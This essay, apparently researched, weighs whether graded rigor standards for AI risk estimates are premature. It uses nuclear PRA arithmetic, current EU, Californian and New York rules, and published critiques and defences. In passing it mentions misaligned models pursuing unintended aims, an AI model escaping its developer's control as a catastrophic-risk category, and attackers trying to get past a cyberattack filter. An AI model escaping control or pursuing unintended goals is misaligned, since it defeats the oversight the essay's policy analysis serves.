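# Are graded quantitative standards for AI risk premature?

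## What a graded standard for AI risk estimates would be

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test what those systems can do, such as whether a model can find flaws in software or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. These tests don't measure how likely those abilities are to lead to harm, or how much harm would result. Some researchers therefore propose that developers estimate both the probability and the size of the harm, and that a published standard grade how rigorous each estimate is. American nuclear engineers have had a standard of this kind since 2002. Critics say one for AI would be premature. They argue that the estimates have little evidence behind them, that a standard would make them look more exact than they are, and that companies would soon learn to get good grades for estimates that understate the risk.

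### How a risk model produces a number

A risk model is an explicit account of how a system could lead to harm, with a probability and a size for each step. The engineering method for building one is probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, which breaks accidents into sequences of events and combines their probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRA rose to prominence in the Apollo program and that the nuclear, chemical and waste industries also use it.

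Suppose that something goes wrong at a plant once every ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. Engineers call this the initiating event. A first safeguard should deal with it, and fails 1 time in 100. A second safeguard then takes over, and fails 1 time in 50. Harm follows only when both fail, and the frequency of that is

0.1 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.00002 a year,

or once in 50,000 years. If the accident would kill 1,000 people, this sequence adds 0.02 expected deaths a year. A real study repeats the exercise for a great many sequences and adds up the results. The sum is the total estimate.

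Analysts draw such a sequence as an event tree, which starts from the initiating event and branches forward according to whether each safeguard works (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). The tree for this example has three endings: the first safeguard works (0.099 times a year), the first fails but the second works (0.00098), or both fail (0.00002). A fault tree starts from a failure and works back to its possible causes, with an OR gate where any one cause is enough and an AND gate where several must occur together. If the first safeguard is an electric pump, its fault tree might have an OR gate over a broken motor, a valve left shut and a failed power supply. The analyst combines the probabilities of those causes to get the pump's 1 in 100 chance of failing.

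Now suppose that both safeguards draw on the same power supply. When the first fails, the reason is often a power cut, which probably disables the second too. If the second fails in half of those cases, the calculation becomes 0.1 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years. That frequency is 25 times the earlier answer. This is called common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that the analyst had counted as separate. An analyst who studied the safeguards one at a time would miss it and report the lower figure, because the second could still fail only 1 time in 50 over all its tests, nearly all of which take place while the first is working.

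The same arithmetic applies to AI. A risk model for cyberattacks may multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that each step of the attack succeeds and by the damage a successful attack does. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, report that most current AI risk models treat those chances as independent, usually without good reason. An AI model that helps an attacker write malicious software will probably also help to hide it, so the steps of an attack succeed together, much as safeguards fail together. The work of checking for such links grows quickly, because five quantities make ten pairs to check and ten quantities make 45.

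### What a grade would rate

The estimates 0.00002 and 0.0005 look equally exact, and a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell whether the analyst searched for shared causes or assumed there were none. A rigor grade is meant to show which the analyst did.

The American nuclear PRA standard calls its grades capability categories, where "capability" means what an analysis can support, not what an AI model can do. The standard originally had three. For Category I, analysts may mostly use generic data from across the industry, and need only show roughly which of a plant's systems matter. For Category II, they must analyze individual components, and must use data from the plant itself for the parts that contribute most to the risk. For Category III, they must treat the smaller contributors with the same care. The categories apply to each requirement separately, so a study can reach Category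 II for pumps but only Category I for human error. A regulator can then ask for the level required for a particular decision.

One requirement for an AI risk model might concern how the steps of an attack depend on one another. At the lowest grade, the analyst would simply state that the model assumes the steps are independent. At a middle grade, the analyst would also recalculate the total assuming strong dependence, and at the highest, would estimate the dependence from experiments. These grades are only an illustration, but they show why a low grade need not mean failure. A rough model may be enough for a developer deciding which safeguard to build first, but not for one claiming that a system's risk is below some limit. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can judge a risk model's quality without considering its use, and they list matching models to uses among the research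 still to be done.

Grading a risk analysis is different from sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are, though people easily confuse the two. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting systems into bands of expected harm, perhaps running from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". The developer commits in advance to precautions for each band. In one example, a 1% chance of serious harm might count as acceptable and a 5% chance as unacceptable.

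Setting a risk threshold is another separate task. A risk threshold is a level of estimated risk above which a developer or regulator must act, such as the line between two tiers. Where to set it depends on how much risk a society will accept. Caputo and colleagues regard that as a political question, which governments have so far left to developers.

A risk model can be excellent or shoddy regardless of how dangerous the system is. If the threshold for the plant is 0.0001 a year, the plant passes on the first calculation and fails on the second, although neither the plant nor the threshold has changed. A rigor grade would let a regulator see that the first calculation was too weak to compare with the threshold, but it would not settle whether the plant's risk is actually below it.

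Caputo and colleagues come close to a ladder of methods. They would have developers use numerical estimates where the risk permits, representative scenarios where it does not, and capability tests where scenarios don't work either. But their choice of method depends on the nature of the risk, whereas under a graded standard it would depend on the decision at stake.

### What developers must do now

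The European Union, California and New York have adopted rules on severe risks from the most advanced AI, but none of these rules requires developers to state the probability of harm as a number.

The European text is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can follow the code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, or show compliance by other means. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing those duties on August 2, 2026. Measure 3.3 of the code, available online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods".

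Jackson and colleagues object that the Code does not define those methods. Its glossary does define "state of the art" as the leading edge of research, governance and technology, a step ahead of best practice. Best practice means whatever providers accept as working best at the time. But the glossary names no method, and specialists have not agreed on one. Risk modeling in the Code means setting out the pathways by which a risk could come about, which does not have to involve probabilities.

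Measure 3.4 requires signatories to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they can do so in words instead of numbers. The examples in the text include a single label such as "moderate", a grid that pairs an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact, and a grid of percentages and sums in euros. Signatories then decide whether a risk is acceptable mainly by using tiers, which they define by what the AI model can do. They may add risk estimates to these definitions, but are not required to.

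One demand in the Code does resemble a grade. Signatories must test AI models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means that the results are accurate within the test, hold outside it, and are the same when someone else repeats the work. However, the Code sets only one level of rigour, and it covers the tests rather than the risk model that analysts build on them. The Code's preamble also includes a principle similar to the idea behind grading, that the depth of an assessment should be in proportion to the risk, but it sets no grades.

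California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, defines catastrophic risk with figures for the size of the harm but describes its probability only in words. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a biological attack or a model's escape from its developer's control. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the act more broadly as covering "catastrophic risk thresholds".

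Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing these risks. They choose their own thresholds for judging whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and describe them in the framework. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. The statute does not require developers to estimate probabilities, and it does not specify a method of assessment. But the framework must cover how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body published a graded standard for risk models, it would therefore be relevant to these frameworks without any new legislation in California.

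New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators rewrote it in 2026 through *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), which defines catastrophic risk and sets publication duties in almost the same words as California's law. Like that law, it requires no numerical estimate and prescribes no method. The act differs from California's in giving a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office might one day spell out what an adequate risk assessment contains.

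Voluntary standards do not fill the gap. ISO 31000 sets out risk management for any kind of organization, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared standards of this type with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found the standards systematic but often abstract, and not designed for the most advanced AI. The companies' frameworks were more specific, but often did not explain how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems.

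No standard for grading AI risk models appears to exist, though the evidence for this is indirect. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed among their research priorities reviewing how other fields judge the quality of risk models and creating quality metrics for AI risk models. Specialists would be unlikely to list this as future work if such a standard already existed.

### Three meanings of "premature"

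Someone who calls a graded standard premature may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

It may be too early to estimate AI risk. On this view, developers should not produce even rough or private figures, because the figures have so little support that they will mislead whoever sees them. Wisakanto and colleagues, for instance, would have assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of naming a single probability. A critic who objects only to false precision could accept these bands, but someone who thinks it is too early to estimate could not.

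It may be too early to standardize. If so, researchers could still build risk models and publish the results, but no committee should yet set rules for doing or grading the work. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which type of model suits which AI risk, and they warn that analysts find it hard to reverse choices about a model's structure. A standard that favored one type of model now might entrench the wrong one.

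Or it may be too early to base decisions on the estimates. Developers could estimate risk and a standard could grade their estimates, but nobody should release or withhold an AI system because its total estimate falls on one side of a threshold. One reason came out of the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Analysts can model only some of the ways in which an AI system might cause harm, so many of their totals are in effect lower bounds. A lower bound above the threshold shows that the risk is too high, but the risk may also be too high when the lower bound is below the threshold.

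If it is too early to estimate AI risk, it is also too early to grade estimates or base decisions on them, since there would be none to use. The reverse does not hold. For example, a person can believe that AI risk figures should not decide anything yet and still want a standard, so that regulators can tell a weak figure from a strong one. The same fact can also matter more to one claim than to another. Nobody has been able to check a model of AI catastrophe against actual catastrophes. This is a strong reason not to base decisions on the model's total, because a wrong total could lead someone to approve a dangerous system. It is a much weaker reason not to estimate, because building the model can expose a missing safeguard or a shaky assumption even when the total is worthless. It gives reasons both for and against standardizing, because graders would lack the usual test of a good model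 but could at least give a lower grade to a model that nobody has checked.

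## The case that such standards are premature

Most critics of AI risk estimates have aimed at something other than a graded standard, such as forecasts of human extinction or risk thresholds. Joined together, though, their arguments make a serious case against one:

1. A probability deserves trust only when past cases, a sound theory or a forecaster's record supports it. The worst AI risks have no such support.
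2. Nobody can list all the ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe, so every total estimate omits an unknown share of the risk.
3. A standard would give these weak figures official standing, fix immature methods in place and hand developers a target.
4. Regulators would therefore make worse decisions with the standard than without it, at least until the estimates improve.

### Where a probability could come from

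In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a skeptic.

One way to justify a probability is to point to past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, known as a reference class. The estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar, which the insurer can tolerate. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable group. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. They grant that the difference is one of degree. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has defended the use of reference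 classes even for surprises like the collapse of the Soviet Union. But they think extinction from AI is much less like any past event than the Soviet collapse was.

A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will cause a global catastrophe, though they have never observed one do so. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because the system is purely physical. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people will govern AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, that would not show whether people could keep control of it.

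Forecasters' remaining option is to ask for trust because they have a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who predicts elections well and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this, because skill at predicting elections doesn't carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that a record can hardly ever show that a forecaster overestimates the probability of very rare events. Without past cases, theory or a relevant record, forecasters rely on judgment, and their estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

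A detailed risk model would not remove the guesswork, because a careful forecaster must also allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and no model can be used to calculate that chance. The plant in the earlier example has a calculated frequency of 0.00002 accidents a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysts have made a serious mistake and that the true frequency is 0.01. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year, five times the calculated figure, so the overall estimate depends more on the guess about the model than on the model itself. However, this is true of any very low estimate, including those for nuclear plants, so it cannot by itself show that AI is a special case.

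### What a government must be able to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is about legitimacy. A government that imposes burdens on people because of a probability owes them a reason, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race, and it can only pass on the reasons that the forecaster gave. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would require people and companies who benefit from open models to make a sacrifice because of a speculative risk.

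They place the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, so they examine why forecasters might overstate the risk but not why forecasters might understate it. That is reasonable in a debate about bans, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs to know about errors in both directions. They also conclude that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. It is hard to see how they can be confident that this probability would rise when they think nobody can estimate it.

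How much the legitimacy argument counts against a graded standard depends on how a regulator uses the standard. If an agency blocks a release because a total risk estimate is above a threshold, the developer can fairly demand an explanation of the figure. If developers only have to show how they reached their figures, the state restricts very little. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for something similar when they call for forecasts to come with a clear account of the process and the evidence, so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough. They don't object to forecasting as research, and they think it may help companies with their own decisions. Their 2024 essay therefore supports the claim that it is too early to base public decisions on estimates of extinction risk, but not the claims that it is too early to estimate or to standardize.

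In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they made the broader claim that "AI risk probabilities lack meaningful epistemic foundations", without limiting it to extinction. They also agree with an earlier analysis by Marchant and Stevens that methods which assess risk before deployment suit AI poorly, because the risks are so hard to ascertain in advance. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage from a shock and help society recover, many of which are useful whatever the size of the risk. But they support the broader claim by citing the 2024 essay, which dealt only with existential risk.

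### Catastrophes that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a different difficulty. An analyst has to identify an event before assigning it a probability. When a regulator reviews a new drug, the possible harms are mostly familiar. Doctors know how to detect liver damage, for example, but not how often the drug causes it. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when people know which events could occur but cannot put probabilities on them. Carpenter and colleagues think that AI presents a worse problem, because nobody has thought of some of the possible catastrophes.

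Suppose a risk model covers three mutually exclusive kinds of AI catastrophe, with chances of 1%, 0.5% and 0.5% over a decade, for a total of 2%. The full chance of an AI catastrophe is that 2% plus the chance of any kind the analysts did not think of, which the model cannot be used to estimate.

The same gap appears when analysts estimate losses. A simple insurance model writes the total loss up to time *t* as

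X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use it, an analyst needs to know how often disasters happen and how their losses vary in size. For floods, historical records supply both. For AI catastrophes there are no such records, and borrowing from other parts of history invites what the essayist Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. This is the tendency to assume that the past already contains the worst that can happen. If the costliest flood on record did $5 billion of damage, an analyst who draws losses only from the record will never simulate a flood that does $6 billion. Carpenter and colleagues warn that AI might open routes to harm that have no precedent at all.

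They still want analysts to make estimates, but propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Repeating this many times would bring more of the possible catastrophes to somebody's attention. They model the proposal on an American program in which insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta, and the program gives insurers the street corner, the quantity of explosive and the wind direction. The program is a precedent for only half of the proposal, though, because insurers estimate their losses but not the chance of the attack.

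The argument therefore counts heavily against a total estimate and much less against an estimate for one well-described scenario. It also does little to support waiting for good data before standardizing, because in medicine standardization helped produce the data. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the standard vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let researchers count and compare the harms of drugs.

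Jackson and colleagues explain that PRA assumes analysts can identify most failure modes, the ways a system can go wrong, before they occur. Analysts can realistically do this for an electric pump, but it is much harder for a large language model, because people use the model for an enormous range of tasks, its mistakes can look like correct answers, and its reasoning is opaque. Attackers also change their tactics when defenders respond, yet most current AI risk models describe one likely attack against one fixed defense.

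Wisakanto and colleagues designed their version of PRA partly to get around this. Their assessors work through categories of what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from a list of known failures. This search will probably turn up hazards missing from a handful of popular scenarios, but nobody can show that it has found them all.

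The Frontier Model Forum, AI developers' own industry body, cites similar difficulties. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes risk thresholds as "currently challenging to implement". Aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. For AI, the Forum points to the lack of historical data, the possibility of unprecedented failures and the difficulty of modeling how an AI system and society affect each other. It favors thresholds defined by capabilities as a compromise, and expects risk thresholds to become more useful "if and when" robust methods exist. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published four months later, still describes risk quantification as "nascent" and notes that the numbers often come from consulting experts rather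 than from historical data.

The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They would have to do much of the work a standard required, so they have an interest in waiting. But independent researchers report the same shortage of data. The companies argue only that it is too early to base decisions on the estimates, which is a narrower claim than the full objection.

### From weak numbers to a weak standard

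If AI risk estimates are poor, a standard could give them low grades. Their poor quality is a reason against having a standard only if grading them would itself do harm.

Some of that harm might come from the authority numbers already have. Narayanan and Kapoor think readers trust a numerical estimate more than a verbal one, even when the number is a guess, because most probabilities people meet in daily life come from a sound method. They describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. An official grade could make this worse. It would rate how rigorous the analysis was, but a minister who reads "once in 50,000 years, highest grade" may well conclude that the risk is small and the matter is settled.

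The committee would also have to decide what the highest grade requires. If it follows nuclear practice and asks for data from the system itself, every model of an AI catastrophe might get the lowest grade, and the grades would not separate good work from bad. If it relaxes that requirement until some models qualify, the highest grade will mean only that nobody can do better at present, and many readers will take it to mean more. It seems best to leave the top grade empty for now and draw finer distinctions lower down, but developers who had paid for an expensive analysis and received a low grade would probably press for a higher one.

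A standard might also entrench the wrong methods. Under the nuclear standard, a higher category generally demands more detail. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that more complex AI risk models are worth building while the data are so poor, and they warned of "a false sense of accuracy". A model with five rough inputs may deserve more trust than one with sixty inputs that experts had to guess, yet a scale copied from nuclear engineering could easily rank the larger model higher. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor worry more generally that regulation can "prematurely freeze" product categories and forms of organization, though they treat this as a reason to make rules flexible rather than to have none.

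How serious the danger is depends on what the standard prescribes. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators can avoid locking in premature safety measures if they limit the risk and leave companies to find ways of reducing it. A graded standard could treat methods the same way, for example by requiring analysts to test for dependence between the steps of an attack without telling them which type of model to use. Researchers could then replace a poor method with a better one.

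The worry about targets is harder to answer. If a company may release its system when the estimated risk is below a threshold, it will want a low estimate, and it can more easily get one when the estimate rests largely on judgment. Koessler and colleagues warn that the estimation process would then give the result an added "veneer of plausibility". They still want companies to define risk thresholds, but to treat them as only one consideration among several.

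*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found a similar weakness in the first version of Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, without rigorously justifying those amounts. Kasirzadeh points out that a company could get its system into a lower tier by arguing for a higher death toll in the definition.

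Both works are about thresholds, which create different incentives from rigor grades. A grade alone gives a company no reason to understate the risk, because a careful analysis can just as well produce a high estimate. But if a regulator compares only highly graded estimates with a threshold, the company gains most from a low estimate with a high grade, and it will look for methods that produce both.

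### How far the case reaches a model of cyberattacks

Extinction is the hardest AI risk to estimate. A graded standard would also apply to models of nearer-term harms, such as cyberattacks by criminals using AI, for which there is more evidence.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, distinguishes randomness from ignorance. When a person rolls a die with some faces hidden, the roll is random, and the person is also ignorant of what the hidden faces show. Probability deals well with randomness, but Lohn considers it a poor tool for existential risk from AI, where ignorance dominates. Lohn considers it often suitable for cyber intrusions, because they are common enough to yield statistics and analysts can trace the chain of events that leads to each one.

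However, Jackson and colleagues report that public databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. Estimates of the damage from a given incident also vary widely. And as more attackers adopt AI, analysts will find it harder to learn how often attacks would succeed without it, which they need to know to estimate AI's effect.

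Experiments can fill part of the gap. In an uplift study, researchers give novices access to an AI model and measure how much better they do at a task such as a hacking challenge. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual parts of a risk model against these results. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against forecasts of extinction gives them little reason to object to these studies. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on them. They also recommend measuring how AI assistance changes people's work, which an uplift study does for attackers. Their 2025 statement that AI risk has no useful reference class is therefore too broad, at least for ordinary cybercrime.

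Their doubts are harder to answer for the largest attacks. A risk model might include 200 attacks a year that cost $1 million each, and a single attack that would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year. The expected losses are $200 million and $10 million a year, so the small attacks seem to matter far more. Given decent records, analysts could check the figure of 200 within a few years, but they couldn't check the 1 in 1,000 that way. If the true chance were 1 in 20, the expected loss from the large attack would be $500 million a year, more than from all the small ones combined. Yet there would still be a 36% chance that 20 years passed without one, so two decades without a large attack would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

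Legislators have written rules about the rare attacks. A developer who modeled only the frequent attacks, for which estimates can be checked, would miss most of what California's definition of catastrophic risk covers. An official who delayed a release because of the 1 in 1,000 figure would have to defend a number that nobody could check. Narayanan and Kapoor think no government should put itself in that position.

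## The case for writing graded standards now

Developers who release an AI system rely on a judgment about how likely it is to cause harm, just as officials who delay one do, but the developers usually haven't written theirs down. Because every release already involves such a judgment, the only choice is between stated and unstated estimates, and this is the first reason to write a standard now. A standard also wouldn't have to demand precision that nobody has, because its lowest grade could ask for a list of scenarios, some rough bounds, a record of the assumptions and an admission that the estimate is weak. Most of the published arguments are about thresholds, company safety policies or regulation in general, so they only partly support grading estimates by rigor.

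### Estimates that nobody writes down

Koessler and colleagues point out that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they start a large training run or release a model. A company might, for example, accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the system's help, without having that figure in mind. Suppose it values the benefits of a release at $1 billion and believes that a certain kind of misuse would do $200 billion of damage. By its own valuation, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of that misuse is below 0.5%, because 0.5% of $200 billion is $1 billion. If the company goes ahead, it acts as though the chance is below 0.5%, even if nobody has tried to estimate it.

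This calculation gives a ceiling rather than an estimate, and it applies only to a company that weighs benefits against harms. A developer may instead follow a rule that it can release any model that passes certain tests. In that case, either the people who wrote the rule judged how likely harm was, or nobody did. Decision-makers can hardly avoid estimating a rough probability, even when they don't need a precise one. This is true even under "maximin", a strategy in which a regulator compares the worst outcome of each policy and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) recommends maximin only when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, so someone has to judge which risks are trivial. Without that condition, maximin would forbid anything that a person could imagine ending in disaster.

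Some developers now state their risk judgments in words. In a 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its rating for risks from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from very low to low. In the document it published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell from the word "low" whether the company now thinks harm is more likely or has become less sure of its estimate. With a separate rigor grade, the company could have reported either change on its own.

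Anthropic did describe its confidence separately for another part of the August report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The admission is useful, but nobody can compare it with another company's.

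Stated estimates may also restrain motivated reasoning. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate. If a company sets its limit beforehand, it can't adjust the limit to fit the estimate, although it then has more reason to produce a low one. *agent-risk* (2026), which presents a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, includes a similar precaution. Evaluators declare the definition of loss and the safety margin before they read the results, because a company could otherwise choose ones that favor approval. A graded standard would extend this precaution to evidence by setting in advance how rigorous an analysis the release required. The developer could not decide afterwards that a less rigorous one was enough.

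However, a company can withdraw a limit it set for itself. Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels. In the third version, Anthropic changed this commitment because the overall risk also depends on what other developers do. Its reason may be good, but the change shows why an outside body should own the standard.

The argument about legitimacy can also support graded standards. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what a government owes to people whose freedom it restricts. Arguably, a developer whose release exposes the public to a risk also owes the public reasons. Ziosi and colleagues note that some rules already require developers to explain why they went ahead with a release, and they list making developers' criteria for acceptable risk comparable as an open problem.

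### Admitting how little anyone knows

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, is the sharpest criticism of unstated estimates. They wrote in their own names for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. They reviewed safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none provided for assigning any probabilities.

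Collman and colleagues think a company that gives no numbers is being overconfident rather than modest. Companies test for the dangerous capabilities they can foresee and treat a model that passes as lacking them, though a pass shows only that the testers did not find them. They also proceed as though no other capabilities matter. Anthropic, for instance, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would have justified leaving it out, but that ignorance did not.

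Some proponents of graded standards want developers to estimate the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the rate at which tests miss dangers, and to say how much remaining risk they would accept. The estimates would even cover catastrophes that nobody has anticipated. These proponents argue that a guess is better than no estimate, because a 20% chance of disaster has very different implications from a 2% or 0.2% chance.

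This last step is weaker than it looks, since a guess does not show which of the three figures is right. But a company that writes "5%" and releases the model anyway has told the public what risk it will accept, and people can object to that without knowing the true figure. Collman and colleagues are not neutral about the result, since they expect honest estimates to show that continued development is reckless. But a company that considers the risk negligible could answer them by publishing its own estimate and reasoning.

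A later review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found a similar gap at Anthropic. The company had promised that before it used models able to replace its entry-level researchers, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". The review found no process for gathering the evidence this explanation would need, and gave the company 10% on that point.

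The lowest grade of a standard could require much less than Collman and colleagues do. The broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues favor would suffice if analysts recorded their assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current assessments often leave assumptions undocumented, so nobody can verify how far a safety claim extends. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the assumption behind each input, along with the evidence for it and the analyst's confidence. When a new kind of attack appeared, the risk model's maintainers could then see which inputs it had made obsolete.

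Jackson and colleagues also argue that building a risk model is worthwhile before anyone has fully quantified it, because the work exposes gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks in the path to harm. If analysts map six routes to a biological attack and find that five require the attacker to grow the pathogen, they learn where a safeguard would do the most good without estimating anything. Rough numbers can also help. If one model puts the annual damage at $50 million and another at $400 million, neither total is very reliable, but both models may rank the same safeguard first. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more to decision-makers than accurate totals.

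### What waiting would cost

Jackson and colleagues point out that to check a model of AI catastrophe against outcomes, analysts would have to wait for the events that the model should help people avoid. A good record so far is also weak evidence of safety. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and that those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

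Casper and colleagues mainly argue that regulators can't count on evidence accumulating while they wait. Companies choose what to disclose, and lawyers advise them not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later show the documents to a jury. A developer with no duty to document risks therefore has a reason not to. Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. That history is a good reason to be suspicious when an AI company asks for more time, but the request may still be justified.

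Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because process rules produce the missing information. Their 15 recommended measures include internal and independent risk assessments.

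A graded standard is a process rule as long as developers only have to publish their estimates and grades. If a regulator blocks releases whose estimated risk is above a threshold, the standard becomes part of a substantive rule, and the argument no longer supports it. Casper and colleagues also treat the burden of process rules as light. They consider the risk of unnecessary paperwork from a duty to register large models practically negligible. An inaccurate risk grade could do more harm than unnecessary paperwork, because it could reassure people about a dangerous system.

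Tokson replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that policymakers have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, and that a rule against imposing burdens based on contestable beliefs would invalidate a vast number of existing laws. He adds that forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction from AI by multiplying the probabilities that people build AI far more capable than themselves, that its goals conflict with theirs, and that it then wipes them out. Each of these has some precedent, he argues, such as the extinctions that humans have caused among other species.

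His first reply is stronger than his second. Splitting the question into three probabilities shows where people disagree, but it doesn't make their product reliable. Suppose the probabilities are 30%, 10% and 10%, which multiply to 0.3%. If each might be three times too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 8%.

Some people will estimate total risk even without standards. Carpenter and colleagues expect that even under light regulation the job of quantifying AI risk "will fall inevitably on firms, regulators, or both". Koessler and colleagues think work on setting an acceptable level of risk should begin early because agreement will be difficult and companies already implicitly choose a level with each release. Agreeing on what makes an estimate adequate would probably take years too.

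### One input at three grades

Suppose a developer uses a filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks, and its risk model includes the probability that the filter fails under attack. The analyst first has to define failure. If the filter misses 1 attempt in 100 and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all the attempts succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 1%. An analyst at any grade should therefore give the probability per attacker and state how many attempts each attacker gets. The requirements in this table are illustrative, and no standards body has proposed them.

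| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Experience with similar filters, or none | Trials in which skilled testers attack this filter, and logs of where it was running | Larger trials by outside teams, and records of real attacks |
| **Independence** | State any assumption that safeguards fail separately | Recalculate the total with strong dependence | Measure how often attackers who beat this filter also beat the next safeguard |
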